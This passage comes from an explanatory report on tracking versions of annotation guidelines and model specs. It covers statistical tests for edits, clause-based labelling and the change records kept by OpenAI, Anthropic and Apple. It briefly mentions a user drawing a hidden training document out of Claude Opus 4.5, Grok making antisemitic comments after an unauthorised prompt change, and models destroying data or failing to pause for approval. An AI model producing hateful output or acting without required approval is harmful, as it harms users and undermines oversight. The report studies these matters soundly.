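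A difference in failure rate between the groups could still be due to the choice of annotators. If the new group had only five people, and one of them failed responses at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the others, the group's failure rate would rise by four points regardless of the guidelines. A test therefore needs many annotators as well as many responses.

The sample also needs enough responses that the changed rule covers. If 2% of a developer's data concerns health, a random sample of 1,000 responses contains only about 20 that the medical rule covers. The developer could instead take 500 health responses and 500 others, then weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose failures rise by ten points among health responses and by 0.2 points among the rest. The other responses would account for about half of the net change in the full dataset because there are so many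 of them, but a sample of 500 is too small to detect a shift of 0.2 points. A double-labelled set is therefore a good way to measure the intended effect of an edit, but small effects elsewhere are hard to rule out with it.

With an AI grader, the developer can relabel the whole set in minutes and so can use larger samples. The comparison still needs a repeat run of the old prompt, and preferably of a few paraphrases of it. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the labels changed because the rule changed or because the grader is sensitive to wording.

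### Training models on each set of labels

Next, the developer trains models on each set of labels. The runs should use the same starting model, responses, settings and length of training, and differ only in the labels. The developer then gives all the models the same prompts and compares their behaviour.

Suppose the old guidelines produce a model that refuses 12% of a set of health questions, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the usual formula is:

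prompts per model = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With refusal rates of 0.12 and 0.15, this gives about 2,000 prompts per model. But that many prompts can show only that two particular models differ. Two models trained on identical labels also differ, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. If the measured refusal rates of repeated runs have a standard deviation of two percentage points, two such models will differ by three points or more about 29% of the time. A developer who trained only one model per version of the guidelines could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the change.

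The remedy is to repeat the runs. The number needed depends on how much they vary compared with the difference that the developer wants to detect:

runs per version = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

With a standard deviation of two points and a difference of three, this gives seven runs per version, or 14 in total.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per version to detect 3 points | Runs per version to detect 1 point |
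|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 | 4 |
| 1 point | 2 | 16 |
| 2 points | 7 | 63 |
| 4 points | 28 | 252 |

The formula assumes that the developer already knows the standard deviation. If the developer has to estimate it from the same few runs, the number of runs needed rises from seven to about eight, and one run is never enough. Adding prompts helps little, because with 2,000 prompts per model, most of the variation comes from training. Even an unlimited number of prompts would only reduce the number of runs needed from seven to about six.

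Pairing the runs may help more. The developer can give both runs in a pair the same random seed, so that the models see the examples in the same order, and then compare the models within each pair. If paired results have a correlation of 0.5, four pairs are enough instead of seven. However, different labels can make paired runs diverge early in training, so the developer has to measure the correlation rather than assume it.

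### How much do repeated runs vary?

Researchers have rarely measured how much chat models vary between training runs, partly because large runs are expensive. Several of those cited earlier trained each model only once.

Figures for small classifiers come from Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*. They trained several kinds of classifier to detect sexist comments, with ten random seeds for each, and always used the same division into training and test data. The standard deviation of the F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, depended on how they set up the task:

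| What the classifier learned to predict | Average F1 for "sexist or not" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 81.7 | 0.6 |
| Which guideline applied, given the guideline's text | 79.9 | 2.2 |
| Which guideline applied, without the text | 71.7 | 2.8 |

The variation differed almost fivefold even though the comments were the same in each case. On sentences from online contracts, the standard deviations ranged from 1.4 to 6.8. These figures measure variation in F1 scores rather than refusal rates, so they can't be used in the example above. But they suggest that a developer should measure the variation in its own setting instead of using a figure from elsewhere.

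Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the estimate is two points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.7, so the developer would need between four and 24 runs per version to detect a rise of three points.

Repeating a run on the same labels also leaves out the variation between annotators. Another panel working under the same guidelines would have produced somewhat different labels, and so a somewhat different model. The developer can include this variation by splitting the annotators for each version of the guidelines into several panels and training each run on a different panel's labels. With a fixed budget, each panel labels less data, which makes individual runs noisier.

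### Which guidelines should the test use?

A changed rule raises a problem when the developer scores the models, because the score depends on the version of the rule used for the test. Grading every model under both versions solves it. Here is an invented example:

| Share of responses that comply | Judged by the old rule | Judged by the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained under the old rule | 90% | 78% |
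| Model trained under the new rule | 84% | 91% |

The new model complies with the new rule 13 percentage points more often than the old model does. A developer who always grades by the current rule might miss this improvement, because they would record 90% before the change and 91% after it.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models followed the spec much better than its best system from May 2024 had. It acknowledged that policy updates might explain some of the difference but believed that most of it came from better alignment.

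The developer should also choose the main outcome before the test. It will want to look at many others, such as the length of answers and the use of lists and disclaimers. But if it tests 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. Unexpected changes are worth testing again in a new set of runs.

Most developers will have to run such tests on small models, since they are unlikely to train a frontier model 14 times to settle the wording of a medical rule. Models differ widely in how they generalise, so a result on a small model is only a guide to what a large one would do. It is most useful for deciding which edits to test further. If seven pairs of small models show no difference, the developer can reasonably spend its remaining budget on other edits.

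### What to store with each label

A developer can run these tests only if it knows which guidelines produced which labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that the preference datasets available to outside researchers typically contain the prompt, the responses and the choice between them. They often include a timestamp, but annotator identifiers are unreliable, and detailed records of who received which tasks are often missing. A company's internal records may be better.

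Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide from a company that supplies annotators to AI developers, recommends numbering every version of the instructions and linking each completed task to the version that applied. Without that link, Mercor warns, a developer may train on outdated data or penalise annotators for "mistakes that weren't mistakes when the data was produced". This is a vendor's practical advice rather than a research finding, but the reasoning is sound. A fuller record would include the following:

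| What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Guideline version, with the exact text | Finding every label made under a rule that has since changed |
| Clause or clauses applied | Working out new labels without asking annotators again |
| Annotator's pseudonym, or the grader's model version, prompt and settings | Separating a change in the text from a change in who applied it |
| Date | Detecting shifts that no recorded edit explains |
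| Screen layout and examples shown | Detecting effects of presentation |
| Model or person that wrote the response | Tracing habits inherited from an older model |

A timestamp is a weak substitute for recording the guideline version, because annotators may keep working from a saved copy for days after an update, and teams may switch on different dates.

Each training run also needs a record of the label versions in the data and their proportions, the text given to any AI grader, the version of the spec and the random seed. A developer who notices an odd habit in the model can then at least find out which guidelines could have caused it.

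### Recording the clause

Ruggeri and colleagues developed guideline-centred annotation to preserve the reason for a label. In ordinary annotation, people read the guidelines and record a category such as "pass" or "fail". In the guideline-centred version, they record only which clauses apply, without seeing the categories. The developer keeps a separate table that converts clauses into categories.

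The medical rule could work like this:

| Clause recorded by the annotator | Label under the old rule | Label under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| States a diagnosis as fact | Fail | Fail |
| Suggests a treatment | Fail | Pass |
| Refuses to give any information | Pass | Fail |
| Gives general information | Pass | Pass |

An answer fails if any of its clauses leads to "fail". An answer that gives general information and suggests standing up slowly would change from "fail" to "pass" as soon as the developer edited the table. An answer that states a diagnosis and suggests a treatment would still fail. This works only if annotators record every clause that applies. If they had stopped after recording "suggests a treatment", the second answer would wrongly pass under the new rule.

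The method can't handle a revision that splits a clause. Suppose the new rule allows a diagnosis when the symptoms clearly support it. The old records put justified and unjustified diagnoses under the same clause, so someone has to recheck those responses. The records still save work, because the developer can find the affected responses and recheck only those.

Ruggeri and colleagues compared the two methods by having one pair of annotators label 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective, while another pair recorded which of 12 guidelines applied.

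| | Ordinary annotation | Guideline-centred annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the category (Krippendorff's alpha), first 100 sentences | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Agreement on the category, second 100 sentences | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Agreement on the guidelines, first 100 sentences | Not recorded | 0.29 |
| Agreement on the guidelines, second 100 sentences | Not recorded | 0.39 |
| Time per 100 sentences | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

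With only two people per method, the small differences in agreement on the category mean little. Agreement on the guidelines, however, was low. The second pair chose different guidelines for 115 sentences but arrived at the same category for 66 of them. Ordinary annotation would have recorded those 66 as agreement. If a revision later moved one of the two guidelines to the other category, the hidden disagreement would appear in the labels. Derived labels can therefore be less reliable after a revision than the original labels seemed to be.

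Recording clauses also added about 90 minutes per 100 sentences, while relabelling the same sentences in the ordinary way would take about 60. At that rate, the method saves time only from the second complete relabelling onwards, and possibly later if most revisions affect a small part of the data. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that their method could limit the work of relabelling when guidelines change, but they did not test it on a revision.

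A developer can reduce the work by recording clauses only for a sample of the data, or only for the subjects on which it expects the rules to change. There is little sign that training on clauses makes a classifier worse. When Ruggeri and colleagues gave classifiers the text of the guidelines and trained them to predict which guidelines applied, the classifiers assigned categories significantly more accurately than ordinary classifiers on two of six tasks and significantly less accurately on one.

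### Which edits should trigger relabelling?

Mercor recommends separate numbers for major and minor changes, such as 2.0 and 2.1, but doesn't define the difference. The distinction between clarifications, changes of rule and changes of presentation could serve as a definition:

| Kind of edit | Version number | Test before release | Old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Minor | Double-labelled set drawn from responses near the clause | Keep, unless labels shift by more than the repeat of the old version did |
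| Change of rule | Major | Double-labelled set, then paired training runs for important rules | Relabel everything under the affected clause, or remove it |
| Change of presentation | Minor | Random assignment to the old and new presentation | Keep, and record the presentation used |

Whether the writer of an edit calls it a clarification or a change of rule should decide only how much testing it gets at first. If a supposed clarification shifts the labels, the developer should treat it as a change of rule. It helps to set the threshold for a shift in advance, for example a net change of two points on the affected responses, because a team that has just finished a rewrite has a reason to explain away an unwelcome result.

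An update to OpenAI's Model Spec on 12 September 2025 shows why the description of a change isn't enough. OpenAI renamed the highest level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above "System", which had previously had equal authority. The renaming alone sounds like a change of presentation, but because of the new ranking, an annotator judging a conflict between a top-level rule and a system message might now have to choose a different response.

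If the model trains on the guideline text itself, a double-labelled set can't rule out that an edit to only the explanation for a rule will change the model's behaviour. The developer has to compare models trained on the old and new texts.

### How OpenAI records changes

OpenAI has the most complete public record of any developer discussed here, though it covers the Model Spec and not the guidelines that annotators receive. OpenAI has published the spec's source text on GitHub since February 2025. The repository also holds an archive of released versions, starting with the second (12 February 2025), and a sample of test prompts. Each prompt file has a tag linking it to a particular part of the spec. A developer with such tags can find the prompts that test a clause when that clause changes.

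At that time, OpenAI also stopped promising a blog post for every update, so readers have to rely on the archive and the release notes, which summarise what changed. The entry for 18 August 2026, for example, lists clearer guidance on how the assistant should relate to teenagers, along with the new section and the clarifications mentioned earlier. The October 2025 entry separately lists expanded guidance on mental health, a new section on users' real-world relationships, and minor copy edits.

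Such summaries don't always reflect how much an edit matters. In September 2025, OpenAI listed its move from refusals to safe completions as part of the last item under "other notable changes", although the move had a large effect on answers to borderline requests. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 this way before it added the change to the public spec. Edits to the spec usually come before changes in the models, but this one came after, so a reader can't infer from the date of an edit when the behaviour changed.

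According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose an edit, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. A record of who approved an edit, and why, would help later authors understand what a clause was for.

The main gap for anyone studying cause and effect is the lack of a clear link between spec versions and models. OpenAI lists model releases and spec updates on the same page, but some entries, such as the one for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, don't mention a version of the spec. OpenAI also makes other changes between spec versions. In the two months after the Model Spec update of 18 December 2025, it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its answers, accidentally cut it further in one setting, rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, and then updated that model's style. An outsider who compared ChatGPT's answers from December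 and February could have mistaken the effects of any of these changes for effects of the spec.

### Anthropic's constitution and Apple's numbered guidelines

Anthropic has replaced its constitution rather than revising it in small steps. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) dates the first version to May 2023, and Fortune (2026) describes it as a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a long document that explains its reasons, because it had come to believe models generalise better from explanations than from standalone rules.

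Between publishing its 2023 principles and its new constitution, Anthropic trained at least one model on a text the public had not seen. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025, soon after the model's release. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Zac and Drake, who work at Anthropic, wrote that the published constitution contains almost all of that text but is more than twice as long. Anyone who tested Opus 4.5 against the 2023 principles would therefore have used the wrong document.

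The version of the constitution also matters for labels, because Claude uses the constitution to write training examples and rank possible responses. Anthropic has promised to keep an up-to-date version on its website, but that promise doesn't cover old versions. The constitution also refers to more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. A change to those guidelines could alter Claude's answer to a question about dizziness even if the constitution stays the same.

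Anthropic already keeps a better record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company lists numbered versions with effective dates, each with a marked-up copy that shows the edits. Version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, version 3.3 on 26 May and version 3.4 on 8 July. The same format would suit a constitution or a set of annotation guidelines.

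Apple numbers the versions of its annotation guidelines, although outsiders know this only from leaks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) describes a document of about 170 pages called "Preference Ranking Guidelines". Version 3.1 dates from 23 September 2024, version 3.2 from 11 November and version 3.3 from 27 January 2025, with no huge changes between them.

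These versions came seven to eleven weeks apart. But according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the contractor Transperfect said it had received more than 70 guideline updates in a year, or about one every five days. The updates may have covered several documents, or many may have been too small to get a new version number. In the second case, "version 3.2" would refer to several slightly different sets of instructions, and a lab that stored only that number with a label could not recover the exact text. Transperfect also said that none of the updates had changed any policy, but a lab would need double-labelled sets to tell whether they had changed the labels.

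### Giving the model its policy at run time

A developer can avoid some of this work by supplying the policy with each request instead of training it into the model. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify content this way. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the content and returns a verdict with an explanation. If the developer edits the policy, the next verdict follows the new version, and restoring the old text undoes the change.

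This also makes testing easier. The developer can run the old and new policies on the same 10,000 responses in an afternoon. The comparison requires no training, so variation between training runs can't affect it. Storing the policy text and the model version with each verdict gives a nearly complete record.

However, OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model reasoning from a policy. Reasoning about every item also takes more time and computing power than running a small classifier, which matters for a service that handles millions of messages. The service can use a fast classifier to select doubtful items and send only those to the slower model. But the fast classifier has learned an older version of the policy, so it may miss items that only the new version prohibits.

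When an AI grader reads the policy at run time, its weaknesses, such as sensitivity to paraphrase, can also affect how the policy is applied. The developer has less time to notice such mistakes when edits take effect immediately, and so should run the double-labelled set before each release.

Finally, a classifier can block a chatbot's answers but can't improve them. If the revised medical rule allows suggestions such as standing up slowly, a classifier with the new policy will stop blocking them, but a chatbot trained under the old rule still won't offer them. To change what the chatbot writes, the developer has to put new instructions in its prompt or train it further. If the developer uses the classifier as a grader in that training, a policy edit again reaches users only through a new training run.

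### Is all this practical?

The most obvious objection is the time it takes. A double-labelled set of 1,000 responses, with three groups each giving three labels per response, requires 9,000 judgments. At the pace of the ordinary annotators in the study by Ruggeri and colleagues, about 36 seconds per sentence, that is 90 hours of work, and chatbot answers take longer to read than sentences. Testing 70 updates a year this way would take 6,300 hours, which is full-time work for more than three people.

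A developer could do less testing by combining small edits into a monthly release and testing the release as a whole. If the labels don't change, then none of the edits had an effect, unless the effects of two edits cancelled out. If the labels do change, the developer can separately test the edits most likely to be responsible. Recording versions takes much less work than testing them, since software can attach the current version to each label automatically, and the record lets the developer investigate later.

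A more serious objection is that much guidance never reaches the document. Annotators ask questions in chats, hear supervisors explain hard cases in training sessions, and learn from reviewers' corrections what the team wants. Mercor notes that teams are tempted to leave clarifications in a chat channel, where newcomers will struggle to find them. It suggests keeping a shared list of questions and decisions, which the developer regularly moves into the instructions. The list won't capture everything, because annotators also pick up conventions that nobody has stated.

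The developer can look for the effects of such guidance without knowing its content by mixing a fixed set of old responses into the annotators' ordinary work each week and checking whether the labels drift. With 200 such labels a week and a failure rate of about 30%, comparing two single weeks would detect only shifts of about nine percentage points or more. Comparing four weeks with the previous four would detect shifts about half as large. A drift that begins on a date with no recorded edit suggests that the guidance changed in a meeting or chat, or that the workforce changed. The developer should replace the responses from time to time, since annotators may start to recognise them.

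Companies may also object that guidelines are confidential, since they can contain commercially valuable methods, and a detailed account of what a safety filter looks for could help people evade it. But a company can keep records without publishing them. It can also publish a hash of each version, the kind of short code that RULERS uses to reveal changes to a checklist. The hash discloses nothing useful about the text, but an auditor or court that later sees the guidelines can use it to confirm that they were in force on a given date, though not that annotators followed them.

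### Should developers report whether models follow the text?

A public changelog records only what a developer says it wants. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that developers should also report how well their models comply with their specs. One of his concerns is that a developer could respond to public criticism by editing its spec without changing the model. Without evidence about behaviour, readers of the new spec couldn't tell whether the model had changed.

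Chan proposes that developers publish a test result for each behaviour in a spec, or explain why there is none. These would go in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model. He points out that the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex discusses measures to stop the model from destroying data but includes no clear test of whether it pauses for approval when it should, which the Model Spec also requires. He also proposes that developers publish regular results from real use, a collected list of serious violations, and an account of their procedures, such as whether a particular employee is responsible for adherence to the spec.

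Those procedures should also control who can change the instructions. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to the system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments. Chan notes that the August 2025 version of xAI's risk management framework didn't describe any measures to prevent such changes. The same safeguards apply to system prompts and annotation guidelines: a named approver, a stored copy of each version and an alert when the text in use differs from the approved one.

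Chan also describes weaknesses in his proposal. Outsiders may be unable to verify the results, and a difference between 95% and 98% adherence may mean little. The pressure to score well could also lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out difficult ones. He suggests developers could pursue difficult goals internally and publish them once they succeed, though the public text would then be a less complete guide to the company's intentions. To protect confidential information, he thinks developers could redact more from public documents than from those they send to, for example, a government client.

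His proposals would be more useful for tracing the effects of an edit if each system card also named the versions of the spec used in training and in testing. This would disclose almost nothing sensitive when the spec is already public, and it would let readers distinguish an improvement in the model from a change in the test.

EU rules cover some of this record-keeping. Under the AI Act, the technical documentation for a high-risk system has to describe labelling procedures where relevant, and developers of general-purpose models have to document how they selected and curated their training data. Companies can also choose to sign the Safety and Security chapter of the accompanying code of practice. Chan explains that Measure 7.1 of that chapter commits signatories to submitting their model specs to the EU's AI Office, and that they may also have to document adherence to those specs where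 a behaviour bears on a systemic risk, such as harmful manipulation. None of these provisions explicitly requires a developer to record which version of its guidelines annotators used for each label.
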